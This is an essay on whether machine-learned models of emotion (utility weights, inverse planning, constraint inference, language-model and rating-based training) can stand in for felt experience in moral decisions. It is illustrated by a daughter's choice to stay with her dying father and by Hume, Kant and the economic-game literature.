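# Learning the weight of human emotions from observation, and whether a learned model can replace felt experience in moral decisions

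## What would a machine have to learn about emotions to take part in moral decisions?

Emotions such as guilt, grief, fear and love influence people's moral decisions, and philosophers have argued for centuries about whether they should. The question now has a practical side because engineers can train computer systems on records of what people choose, say and show when they feel an emotion. Such a system can then estimate what a person will feel and how much the feeling will influence their decision. Affective computing, which combines computer science with the psychology of emotion, works on problems of this kind. It remains unsettled whether what a machine learns about emotions from observation can play the same role in moral decisions as emotions play in the people who feel them.

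### Ana's decision

Suppose Ana, an engineer, is offered a two-year post abroad that would double her salary. The employer will not hold it open. Her father's doctors expect him to live about six months. Her brother lives near him and could look after him, and her father has told her to go. She turns the post down. When a friend asks why, she says she couldn't have left her father. An adviser must now say whether she did right. The adviser may be a person who has lost a parent, or a machine trained on thousands of accounts by people in Ana's position. Either adviser would have the same facts about the salary, her father's life expectancy and her brother.

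Nothing physical kept Ana at home. Her "couldn't" describes an emotional constraint, a limit that a person's feelings place on what they can do, bear or forgive. A constraint differs from the weight of an emotion, which is how much a feeling counts against money, duty or other goods when the person chooses. Some salary would have outweighed Ana's grief if it has only a weight, but none would have if it is a constraint in the strict sense. In that case, an adviser who suggests that she ask for more money has misunderstood her.

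### What an emotion is

Emotion has no agreed definition, as both the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) explain. Researchers agree more on what a typical episode contains. Suppose Ana's brother calls with news of a serious diagnosis. She sees the news as a loss (the evaluative component), her heart pounds (physiological), she feels dreadful (phenomenological), her face falls (expressive), she starts looking up trains (behavioural), and she can think of nothing else (mental).

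Theorists disagree about which of these parts are essential to an emotion. William James held in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of the bodily changes. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum identified emotions with judgments, so Ana's grief would be, roughly, her judgment that she is losing someone who matters to her. Others define emotions as states that motivate. Each view has problems. If James is right, it is hard to see how Ana could give reasons for her grief, since people don't give reasons for sensations such as the taste of chocolate. The judgment view doesn't easily explain how a passenger can judge that flying is safe and still be afraid of it.

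This dispute affects what a machine can learn about emotions from observation. A camera can record Ana's face, a wristband can record her pulse, and a transcript can record what she says about the news, but no instrument records how the evening felt to her. If the feeling is the essential part of an emotion, a system trained on these records learns only what accompanies the emotion. The records may contain much of what matters if the evaluation is essential instead.

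On a workable definition, close to one by the psychologist Klaus Scherer, an emotion is an episode in which most of these components change together in response to something the person cares about. Felt experience is the phenomenological component alone, or what it is like to undergo an emotion or a pain. Philosophers who take emotions to be beliefs about value have often treated felt experience as merely accompanying the emotion. The dissertation *Feelings and Emotional Evaluation* (2004) defends the opposite view, that an emotion evaluates its object through feeling. A functional emotion is an internal state that affects behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not it is felt.

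Emotions arise from appraisal, a person's evaluation of an event against what they wanted and expected. That is why the brother's call would leave a stranger unmoved. Magda Arnold, who brought the idea into psychology in 1960, proposed that people appraise circumstances as good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. Fear comes from appraising something as bad, not yet present and hard to avoid. Richard Lazarus later used six dimensions: whether the event bears on the person's goals, whether it helps or hinders them, how it involves the self, who deserves blame or credit, how well the person can cope, and what they expect to follow. On this account, people feel guilt when an event matters to them, goes against their goals, involves a moral transgression and is their own fault, however well they can cope and whatever they expect to follow. If Ana had gone abroad and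 her father had died while she was away, this account would predict guilt if she saw her leaving as a wrong she had done, and something closer to plain sadness if she saw only the loss.

One theory of this family, Reisenzein's belief and desire theory, already resembles a computer program. One mechanism compares each new belief with the person's existing beliefs, and another compares it with their desires. Suppose Ana wants her father to live but believes he will die by spring, and a scan then shows that the disease has retreated. The comparison with her belief produces a signal of disconfirmation, which she experiences as surprise. The comparison with her desire produces a signal of fulfilment, which she experiences as pleasure, and the two blend into joy or relief. Both comparisons would be easy to program, but programming them would not show that the machine experiences anything.

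Much of the evidence in appraisal research comes from people's own reports, and critics have objected that these may show what people believe makes an emotion appropriate instead of what causes it. A system trained on written accounts of guilt might likewise learn what people commonly believe about guilt and miss some of how it works.

An emotion can also fit a situation or be out of place in it. Fear fits danger, and anger fits a slight. With her brother at hand and her father's blessing, Ana might have wronged nobody by going. She might even agree with that and still feel guilty, just as the passenger stays afraid. Philosophers call such emotions recalcitrant. Ana's adviser needs to know both what she would feel and whether that feeling would fit, and a system that has learned only the first cannot tell her adviser the second.

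### Four jobs that an emotion does

In Ana's decision, her emotions signal what matters. Dozens of facts bear on the post, including tax, housing and her career, but her dread at the thought of her father dying without her there draws her attention to one of them before she has compared any. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa described emotions as mechanisms that control what stands out to us among far more things than anyone could attend to. Christine Tappolet compares them to perceptions. Fear gives a person some reason to believe that a thing is dangerous, though further evidence can defeat that reason. For example, a visitor on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon feels fear even though the platform is safe.

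Emotions also set how much a thing matters to a person. Two daughters may both notice that their father will be alone, but this matters more to one than the other, and only one goes abroad. Bennett Helm describes emotions as feelings of import, where a thing has import for a person if it is worthy of their attention and action. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) describes a similar function in more mechanical terms. He describes affect as a capacity of the brain to combine many streams of information and evaluation, and so to redirect attention, memory, inference and motivation together. He suggests that designers of artificial systems might copy this function.

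A machine would also have to learn how emotions push people to act. Arnold equated emotion with a felt tendency towards what a person appraises as good and away from what they appraise as bad. A questioner on the website AskPhilosophers imagined a virus that destroyed everyone's emotions but left their reasoning intact. Papineau and Gentzler (2006) replied separately. On the views David Papineau finds plausible, people would still judge cheating to be wrong but would probably no longer have a motive to avoid it. He added that they might be unable to decide anything effectively, and cited a brain-damaged patient who could list the pros and cons of two appointment days but never chose between them.

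Finally, emotions tie Ana to other people. If she had left, her brother might have resented it, she might have felt guilty and apologised, and he might have forgiven her. Each step depends on the other person believing the feeling is real. Railton accepts that guilt and forgiveness greatly improve life under shared norms, but he doubts that such a life requires them. Governments and companies have no feelings of their own, but they make commitments, keep many of them, and negotiate when their aims conflict with other people's. This is a fair point about cooperation, but it is less clear that it covers apology, because Ana's brother may want her to be sorry and not just to do better in future.

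### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

The word "empathy" covers two capacities an adviser might have. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, and affective empathy is being affected by those feelings oneself. A friend who winces at Ana's news has affective empathy, while a skilled swindler may have plenty of cognitive empathy and use it to choose when to deceive someone.

A machine could plausibly acquire cognitive empathy from data by using a learned proxy, which is a quantity or internal representation that is fitted to data about people and stands in for a feeling in the machine's decisions. The proxy might be a number for how guilty Ana would feel, or a pattern inside a neural network that changes when a text describes guilt. Railton argues that an artificial system could simulate other people's states without "reliving the experience". He attaches two conditions: the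 system must become skilled at modelling those states from observed behaviour, and it must give intrinsic weight to other people's goals when it compares possible actions. Meeting one condition does not help to meet the other. The swindler, for example, is skilled at modelling people's feelings but gives their goals no intrinsic weight.

Railton draws an analogy with translation. A system might translate a French line about the snows of yesteryear into suitable English, capturing its tone and meaning, without feeling nostalgia. The analogy supports him when only the output matters, since readers judge a translation by its text. Ana's case is harder because people judge advice by who gives it as well as by its content.

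### Hume and Kant on feeling and duty

Whether it would matter that a machine feels nothing depends on what moral judgment is, and the main positions on that question are still those of two eighteenth-century philosophers.

David Hume argued in Book III of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that morality rests on sentiment. He wrote that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find passions, motives and thoughts, but no fact that is the vice. You find the vice only when you look into yourself and feel disapproval. He made the same case with an example close to Ana's, ingratitude to parents, which he thought the most horrid of crimes. An oak drops a seed, which grows into a tree that destroys its parent. The sapling has the same relation to the oak as a murderous child has to a parent, since each destroys what gave it life, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume concluded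 that if reason discovers only relations and facts, reason alone cannot have discovered the guilt.

Hume's other argument is that morality moves people to act, which reason cannot do by itself. Reason can affect conduct only by informing a person that something they would want or fear exists, or by showing them how to get what they already want. This argument leads to his best-known line, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", which *Hume's Ethics* (2023) quotes as an aphorism that readers remember at the expense of the subtleties. Hume based moral judgment on calm sentiments that people can cultivate, not on bursts of emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that these sentiments must come from an unbiased point of view, after reason has established the facts.

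Immanuel Kant, in the *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), put the source of duty in reason. He wrote that the rule against lying holds for every rational being, not only humans, so its basis cannot lie in human nature. He imagined a philanthropist whose own sorrow has extinguished all his sympathy, and who helps people anyway because it is his duty. Kant claimed that only then does the man's action have genuine moral worth. A man cold by temperament could likewise reach a higher worth than good nature gives. Kant thought we can have a duty to show practical love, which lies in the will, but not to feel affection. On this view, whether staying is right depends on whether Ana could will the principle she acts on as a law for everyone, not on her grief.

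Many readers find this cold, especially when applied to family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant's defenders answer that he didn't object to sympathy and denied only that it should be decisive. Goy points out in *Immanuel Kant on the Moral Feeling of Respect* that Kant also thought one feeling, respect for the moral law, was necessary for an action to be moral.

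Hume and Kant would find different things missing from a machine that feels nothing. If Hume is right, it could hold every fact about Ana, her father and the post and still lack the sentiment that turns facts into a verdict. It could report what people with sentiments would approve of, much as a colour-blind person with a light meter can report which apples are red, but it would need some substitute for passion before it acted on the report. If Kant is right, a lack of sympathy disqualifies nobody, but the machine would need a will that recognises a law as binding on itself, and perhaps the feeling of respect as well. It is not obvious that any amount of data about human grief would supply either.

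But facts about feelings matter under both views, and under others too. Gentzler gives the example of a utilitarian who holds that the right act produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, whatever anyone feels about that principle. That utilitarian must still know what people feel, because their attachments partly determine how much pain an act will cause. Kant also thought that deciding where a moral law applies requires judgment sharpened by experience. An adviser who knew nothing about grief would serve Ana badly under any of these theories.

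### Four questions about substitution

Whether a learned proxy can substitute for a feeling is several separate questions, and a system might do well on one and badly on another.

The machine would have to predict what people will feel. For instance, it would have to predict that Ana will feel guilty abroad even with her father's blessing, or that she will feel some relief along with her grief when he dies. Researchers could check these predictions against what she later says and does, though her account of her own feelings may not be accurate. The same caution applies when checking predictions made by people.

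A machine would have to learn how much weight to give people's feelings. It can infer people's beliefs and preferences by working out which ones would make their choices sensible, which researchers call inverse planning. It might then give guilt the weight that Ana gives it, or the weight that it deserves. A model that matched the average daughter could be wrong about Ana, and one that matched Ana exactly would copy any mistake she was making.

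Ana's dread moves her to act, but a machine's accurate estimate of that dread affects its choices only if some part of its design makes them depend on the estimate. Engineers can build that dependence. People who agree about all the engineering can still disagree about whether the system would then care about Ana or only behave as if it did.

It is unclear whether a learned model can give a machine the understanding and the standing that a decision-maker needs. Understanding means grasping what is at stake for Ana in losing her father, and people can dispute whether someone who has never felt a loss can do that from descriptions. Standing concerns who may properly decide and answer for the result. It raises the question of what makes something a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Some philosophers deny that a machine without feelings could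 be one. Ana might welcome advice from a system that had correctly predicted all her feelings and still refuse to let it decide for her, and its accuracy would not settle whether her refusal was unreasonable.

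## How can the weight of an emotion be inferred from what people do and say?

Ana gave up a doubled salary for two years to stay with her father. Unless she misjudged her own interests, staying was worth at least as much to her as the extra pay. If she had gone, the extra pay would have set an upper limit on what staying was worth to her. Economists measure feelings in roughly this way, by giving people choices in which acting on a feeling means giving up money and observing how much money it takes to change the choice. To turn those choices into a number, they need a formula that specifies what the feeling responds to.

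### Putting a feeling into a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the simplest models predict that a person will choose the outcome with the highest number. If Ana's utility were just her income, the model would predict that she takes the post. A modeller who thinks a feeling also matters can add a term for it.

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, did this for people's dislike of unequal outcomes, which they called inequity aversion. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, the player's utility is:

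U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Only one of the two penalties applies at a time. The weight α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β measures how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never larger than α, because people generally suffer more from inequality that hurts them, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A player with a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. A player with a β of 1 would throw a dollar away just to be less far ahead, and Fehr and Schmidt thought this very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with an α of 4 would give up one dollar to cost a richer opponent 1.25 dollars.

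Choices in the ultimatum game can be used to measure how much a person dislikes getting less than someone else. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Fehr and Schmidt found that across many experiments, most proposers offered between 40% and 50%, and almost none offered less than 20%. Responders often rejected low offers, although someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. If a responder is offered 30 out of 100, accepting gives her a utility of 30 − 40α, where 40 is how far behind the proposer she would be and α is the weight she gives to being behind. Rejecting gives her 0, so if she rejects the offer, her α must be above 0.75. A responder who accepts 20 out of 100 must have an α below a third. A few such offers to the same person narrow down α quickly.

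It is less clear which feeling α measures. The responder may have envied the proposer, been angry at the insult, or followed a rule about fair shares. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that people care about each other's intentions, but did not model them explicitly because doing so would have made the theory much harder to apply.

Guilt needs a different formula because it depends on what somebody else was counting on. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, began with the amount by which one player lets another down. This is the gap between the money that the other player expected before the game and the money they actually got, or zero if they got at least what they expected. Part of this gap may be outside the first player's control, so the formula removes it:

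U = m − θ × (D − Dmin)

Here m is the player's own money, D is the other player's shortfall, and Dmin is the smallest shortfall the player could have caused by acting differently. θ is the player's sensitivity to guilt, meaning how much guilt weighs against money. It can differ between relationships, so Ana might have a high θ towards her father and a low one towards her employer. Models like this, in which utility depends on beliefs, belong to psychological game theory, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2022) later surveyed in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*.

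Ana can't see what her father expects, so she has to act on her belief about it. He has told her to go. If she believes he really expects her to leave, leaving wouldn't let him down, and this formula predicts no guilt. So either she doubts that he meant it, or something other than guilt in this sense holds her back.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg say that their formula does not represent a utility that the player "experiences". The player tries to maximize the formula's expected value and may never find out what the other person expected. Guilt can also influence a choice without anyone feeling it, because a person who expects to feel guilty can avoid it by behaving well. The people whom guilt influences most may therefore show very little of it, so a machine that learns only from displays of guilt could badly underestimate its weight. These people's choices would be better evidence of that weight.

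The same paper distinguishes this simple guilt from guilt about being blamed. Suppose Cleo has 2 dollars, and two other players each decide privately whether to steal from her. A lone thief gets both dollars, and two thieves get one each. Cleo sees only that her money is gone, not who took it. A player with simple guilt who steals alone gains 2 but feels guilt of 2θ, so they won't do it if θ is above 1. If Cleo suspects both players equally, a player who minds only her blame feels half as much guilt, and is deterred only if θ is at least 2. An observer could therefore learn which kind of guilt a person has by checking whether they behave differently when nobody can identify them.

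A high weight on guilt doesn't always benefit the person the guilt is directed at. In another of the paper's examples, a player chooses between giving Bob 5 dollars for certain and a gamble that gives him 0 or 12 with equal probability. The player's own money is the same either way. The gamble gives Bob 6 on average. If he expects that amount, losing the gamble would leave him 6 short half the time, while the safe option would leave him only 1 short. Even a slight aversion to guilt makes the player choose the safe option, because the formula counts disappointments but not pleasant surprises. A system that simply applied a learned θ would make the same choice.

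### A trust game worked through

In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, the money grows, and the trustee decides how much to give back. Suppose the trustee holds 40, believes the investor expects 20, and can return either 20 or nothing. Her utility is the money she keeps minus θ times any shortfall from the expected 20.

If she returns 20, she keeps 20 and there is no shortfall, so her utility is 20. If she returns nothing, she keeps 40 but leaves the investor 20 short, so her utility is 40 − 20θ. Returning the money is better when 20 > 40 − 20θ, or θ > 1. One of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples works the same way, with a threshold of 3/2.

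A single choice reveals only whether a trustee's θ is above or below 1. Suppose an experimenter runs the game with many trustees and 73% return the 20. If they all had the same θ and never made mistakes, they would all have done the same thing. A common solution is to assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't, and that they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The logistic rule expresses this:

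P(return 20) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

Here d is the utility of returning 20 minus the utility of returning nothing, or 20(θ − 1). The precision λ measures how reliably people choose the option with the higher utility for them. They choose at random when λ is zero and almost always choose that option when λ is very large.

A share of 73% means λd is about 1. If λ is 0.1, d is 10 and θ is 1.5. If λ is 0.2, d is 5 and θ is 1.25. The trustees may feel guilt strongly and choose carelessly, or feel it less and choose more carefully. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. Running the same game with another thousand trustees would estimate the share more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

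What separates them is a change in the price. In a second condition, each unit that the investor receives costs the trustee two. Returning 20 now takes everything she has, so its utility is 0. Returning nothing still has a utility of 40 − 20θ. The difference d becomes 20(θ − 2), which is negative for both versions, so both predict that most trustees will keep the money. But they disagree about how many:

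| Version | Share returning 20 at the normal price | Share returning 20 at double the price |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1.5, λ = 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| θ = 1.25, λ = 0.2 | 73% | 5% |

With only a few dozen trustees, an experimenter could usually tell 27% from 5%. The experimenter could also reverse the calculation to find λ and θ. Between the two conditions, λd falls by 20λ whatever θ is, so the drop gives λ, and the first condition then gives θ.

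All of this assumes the experimenter knows what the trustees believe. If the trustees thought the investor expected only 10, returning nothing would leave a shortfall of 10 instead of 20. The same 73% with a λ of 0.1 would then imply a θ of 3, twice the earlier estimate. This is one reason to ask people what they believe as well as watch what they do.

Inequity aversion could also explain the trustees' behaviour. If the investor has nothing left, a trustee who keeps all 40 is 40 ahead, and she would prefer an even split if her β is above 0.5. To tell guilt from inequity aversion, the experimenter could let trustees return any amount and tell them truthfully that the investor expects 10. A trustee who is averse only to guilt would then return 10 if her θ is above 1, while one who dislikes being ahead would still return 20.

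### From one choice to twenty emotions

A fitted θ gives Ana's adviser one number for one feeling, but Ana's situation involves several, and the adviser wants to know which she will have. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, built a model that starts from a person's choice and predicts 20 emotions, including guilt, envy, relief and gratitude.

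One study used "Split or Steal", a game from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two players talk in front of an audience, usually promising to share, and then secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would always steal, but contestants split about half the time.

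The first part of the model uses inverse planning to infer a player's motives. It first simulates players who choose by a version of the logistic rule. Each simulated player has a weight for money and, following Fehr and Schmidt, one for not ending up ahead and one for not ending up behind. Three more weights represent how much the player cares about what the audience will think of those motives. Each player also has a belief about whether the opponent will split.

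The model then reverses the simulation with Bayes's rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose half of all players strongly dislike leaving an opponent with nothing, and 80% of them split, compared with 40% of the others. Out of 100 players, 40 from the first group and 20 from the second will split. Someone who sees a player split should therefore raise the probability that the player has this dislike from a half to two thirds. Houlihan and colleagues' model updates all six weights and the belief together in the same way. When the researchers showed people a player's choice and asked what had motivated it, their answers closely resembled the model's.

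The second part computes the player's appraisals of the result. The model calculates how good the result is by the player's values and how far it differs from what the player expected. It also compares the result with what would have happened if either the player or the opponent had chosen differently. It makes these comparisons for money, fairness and reputation, and produces 19 appraisals in all.

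The last part turns appraisals into emotions. Instead of defining guilt or envy themselves, the researchers asked 554 people to predict how strongly players would feel each of the 20 emotions in different games, and fitted a function from the appraisals to the answers. They designed the fitting so that each emotion would depend on only a few appraisals. In the fitted function, envy rises when a player who minds being behind ends up further behind than he expected, and when the opponent's other choice would have spared him. Observers thought that a software engineer would mind being behind more than a city councilman would. So when both had split and both opponents had stolen, the model predicted more envy for the engineer, as the observers did.

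To test the model, Houlihan and colleagues collected predictions from another 1,512 people about 20 players, each shown with a photograph and a short description such as a job. They compared the model's predictions with people's using a concordance coefficient, which is 1 when the two agree exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. They also tested two reduced versions of the model. One skipped inverse planning, so it gave every player the same typical motives regardless of their choice. The other kept only the appraisals about money.

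| Version of the model | Match to all emotion ratings | Match to how a particular player differs from the typical one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Without inverse planning | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Without social values | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The version without social values largely failed on guilt, envy, gratitude and respect, as one would expect. It also did badly on joy, because observers thought that a player who shared the pot would be about as happy as one who stole all of it, even though the thief had twice the money.

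The right-hand column matters more for Ana. The version without inverse planning fitted the overall ratings fairly well but was almost useless for telling one person from another, so an adviser could do well on average and still know almost nothing about Ana. Even the full model reached only 0.439, partly because the observers disagreed about how to adjust their predictions for each player.

Houlihan and colleagues say that they set out to model people's intuitive theory of emotion and didn't test whether that theory is accurate, so these figures don't show that the model predicts what players feel. If observers are wrong about how envious software engineers are, a better model of the observers will be wrong in the same way. The 20 emotions also exclude hope and fear because those concern events that haven't happened yet, as does Ana's dread of her father dying while she is away. And the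 model stops once the player has reacted, whereas real emotions influence the next decision. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (Patrício and Jamshidnejad, 2022) describes a hand-built model, fitted to 15 people, in which emotions do change a person's goals.

### Learning what people never do

A large enough cost can outweigh any finite θ. A trustee with a θ of 1.5, for example, will let the investor down once returning a unit costs her more than 1.5. If Ana's "couldn't" expresses a strict constraint, no finite θ can represent it. Some robotics researchers have worked on a similar problem, because a car should avoid pedestrians however much time it would save by hitting them.

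Their methods grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. An engineer describes the situations a person can be in and the actions available in each, and the computer searches for a reward function that would make the person's recorded behaviour sensible. Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related to inverse planning, but engineers usually apply it to long sequences of actions, such as a route through a building, rather than single choices.

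Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a simple reward with a few absolute prohibitions often explains behaviour better than a complicated reward does. They therefore took the reward as known and asked what the person must be treating as forbidden. In their model, the probability of an allowed path is:

P(path) = e^R / Z

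An allowed path has probability e^R/Z, where R is the path's total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all allowed paths. A forbidden path has probability zero. Forbidding a path that nobody took removes its term from Z, which makes every path that people took more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the paths with the most total probability under the original model, without ruling out any path that somebody took.

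Suppose 20 people each turned down a good job abroad while a parent was dying, and a model based on income and career gave each a 60% chance of accepting. The chance of all 20 refusing would be 0.4^20, or about one in 90 million. Adding the constraint "never leave a dying parent" raises that chance to 1, so the method would add it. If the job were so bad that the model gave each person only a 2% chance of accepting, the chance of all 20 refusing would be about 67% without the constraint, so adding it would explain little. Scobee and Sastry saw the same thing in a simulated grid, where their method didn't mark one forbidden diagonal move because it led away from the goal and was unlikely to be made anyway.

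The method could not have inferred the constraint if even one of the 20 had left. Scobee and Sastry require every recorded path to respect a constraint perfectly, which they name as a weakness. This weakness is serious for emotions, because someone will nearly always have left. An engineer could instead apply the method to one person at a time, but few people face Ana's decision more than once.

The method can also forbid too much, because the constraint that best fits any set of records is a ban on everything people weren't seen doing. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit, and stopping when the next would improve it by less than a set threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another safeguard, a penalty that grows with the number of constraints.

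The researchers tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room. They first learned a reward from walks across the empty floor, then put an obstacle in the middle and recorded new walks. The method correctly inferred that something was blocking the centre. It marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, though enough to make walking through the rest unlikely, and it also marked three free squares.

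This before-and-after comparison could help with Ana. Her adviser might know which jobs she accepted and refused before her father fell ill, and could estimate from them how much she values money, interesting work and living near her family. If those values predict that she would take the post, her refusal suggests that something new is holding her back. Her refusal still wouldn't show whether this is a constraint or only a very large weight, since she would stay at this salary in either case. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2022)* points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. These methods therefore usually assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits.

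Later work has loosened some of the original assumptions. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the list of forbidden squares with a neural network that estimates what is allowed. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) alternates between training an imitator to collect as much reward as it can and treating as forbidden the places where the imitator goes but the human expert doesn't. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints on the order of events. Many emotional constraints have this form. Ana, for example, might gladly take the same post a year after her father's death. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) gives each action a value that combines its reward with an estimate of its safety, so that caution doesn't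 make the system miss most of the reward.

People also differ in what they want while sharing some constraints. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to learn both at once. Their simulated walkers crossed a small grid where some liked grass, others liked rocks, and none could enter water. The method received 20 unlabelled routes, sorted them into two groups, estimated each group's tastes, and inferred which squares were closed to everyone. Its error in recovering the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. But separating the tastes seems to explain little of this improvement. Over 50 simulated datasets, the method's average error was only slightly higher when it treated all the walkers as one group (0.0267) than when it used two groups (0.0233).

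The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that no walker had happened to visit. The equivalent mistake with people would be to conclude that nobody in a village could bear to leave their parents, when nobody there had ever been offered work elsewhere. Shah and colleagues add that their method can't represent soft limits, which people usually respect but occasionally break. They suggest using it for cancer treatment, where patients share clinical limits but differ in how much suffering they will accept to live longer. A patient's fear of a treatment may well be a soft limit.

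### What language models learn from text and from ratings

The methods so far need a researcher to decide in advance which feelings or limits might matter. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts without a list of them. It is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

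Suppose a passage reads, "He died while she was abroad, and though he had told her to go, she never stopped feeling", and the next word is "guilty". A model that gives "guilty" a probability of 10% receives a penalty of 2.3, compared with 0.9 for a model that gives it 40%. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce such penalties over an enormous number of passages, and nobody has to label the emotions in them. To keep reducing the penalties, the model has to learn whatever makes human writing predictable, and people's emotions are a large part of that. The model predicts better if it has learned that people often feel guilty about leaving even with permission, or that they are likely to apologise to a brother who stayed.

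Text also contains evidence about weight. Memoirs, letters and advice columns describe what people gave up for someone and what they later wished they had done. A model that predicts these accounts well must have learned something about how much weight people usually give grief relative to a career. But the learned proxy is spread across many numbers, so an engineer can't read off a single θ, and the model may give guilt different weights depending on how someone phrases the question.

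The model learns from what people write, which isn't a fair sample of what they feel or do. Someone who agonised over leaving a parent is more likely to write about it than someone who left without much trouble. Novelists prefer dramatic choices. People may also describe a decision as impossible when they would have made it for more money. Training penalises the model only for mispredicting words, so it doesn't correct these distortions when they are common in the text.

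A model may also learn a shortcut that works for most text. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, gave four models written versions of "Split or Steal" and of similar dilemmas about business and relationships. Choosing among six emotions, the models picked the one that appraisal theory predicts between 52% and 58% of the time. When a story described the outcome as unfair, some models predicted strong anger whatever had happened in the game. They also made little use of who was responsible, which would be a serious gap in judging guilt, since guilt on Lazarus's account depends on a person being at fault. However, three of the four were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

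Companies then train their models further on human ratings. In the usual method, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other. The formula is the logistic rule from the trust game, with scores in place of utilities. Companies then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from what it learned from text.

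Suppose Ana asks whether she was right to stay. After its first training, a model might be equally likely to reassure her or to tell her that some people in her position regret the lost career. If raters prefer reassurance, that answer will score higher. With a typical form of the penalty, training multiplies the odds of each answer by e^(s/k), where s is its score and k is the strength of the penalty. If reassurance scores one point more and k is 0.5, the odds go from even to about 7 to 1, and the model reassures her 88% of the time. It may still have learned from text that some carers regret staying, but it will mention this much less often.

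Ratings can also correct errors that a model learns from text. If a model has learned from novels that every daughter who leaves is tormented by guilt, raters who know better can mark down answers that assume this. But a rater's approval is different evidence from a choice like Ana's, because the rater gives up nothing by preferring an answer that puts family first. The same rater might have taken the job. Raters also often follow written guidelines, so a company's views about good advice can affect the weight its model gives to guilt.

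Combining many raters' choices into one score can also hide how strongly they disagree. If half the raters want Ana's answer to stress her duty to her father and half want it to stress her freedom to go, the two answers get equal scores. A model trained on those scores cannot distinguish people who disagree strongly about what a daughter owes her father from people who don't care which answer she gets.

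## Why does behaviour alone leave open what an emotion means to a person?

Anyone who infers the weight of a feeling from choices must assume something about how well people pursue what they want. The logistic rule, for example, assumes that trustees usually choose the option they prefer and make mistakes at random. If that assumption is wrong, the same choices imply different feelings. Ana might have refused the post because she values being with her father, or because she felt a dread she would be glad to lose. An adviser who knew everything she had ever done might still not be able to tell which.

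### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this problem a precise form. They describe a person with two unknowns. The reward function R says how much the person wants each possible action in each situation. The planner p turns R into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The behaviour π is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, so:

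p(R) = π

At best, an observer learns π and has to work back to p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any R. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. So if an adviser assumes nothing about Ana's planner, her refusal is compatible with her wanting anything at all. Three extreme explanations fit everything she does:

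| What Ana wants | How she pursues it | Her answer to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | No |
| To do anything but what she does | Perversely, always choosing what she wants least | No |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores her wants | No |

Nobody would believe the second or third explanation. Yet Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule them out, even though a daughter who always acts against her own wishes sounds needlessly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. To turn a program for any Ana into one for her perverse opposite, a programmer reverses both what she wants and how she pursues it. Together, the reversals leave her behaviour unchanged and add almost nothing to the program's length, so the two explanations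 are about equally simple.

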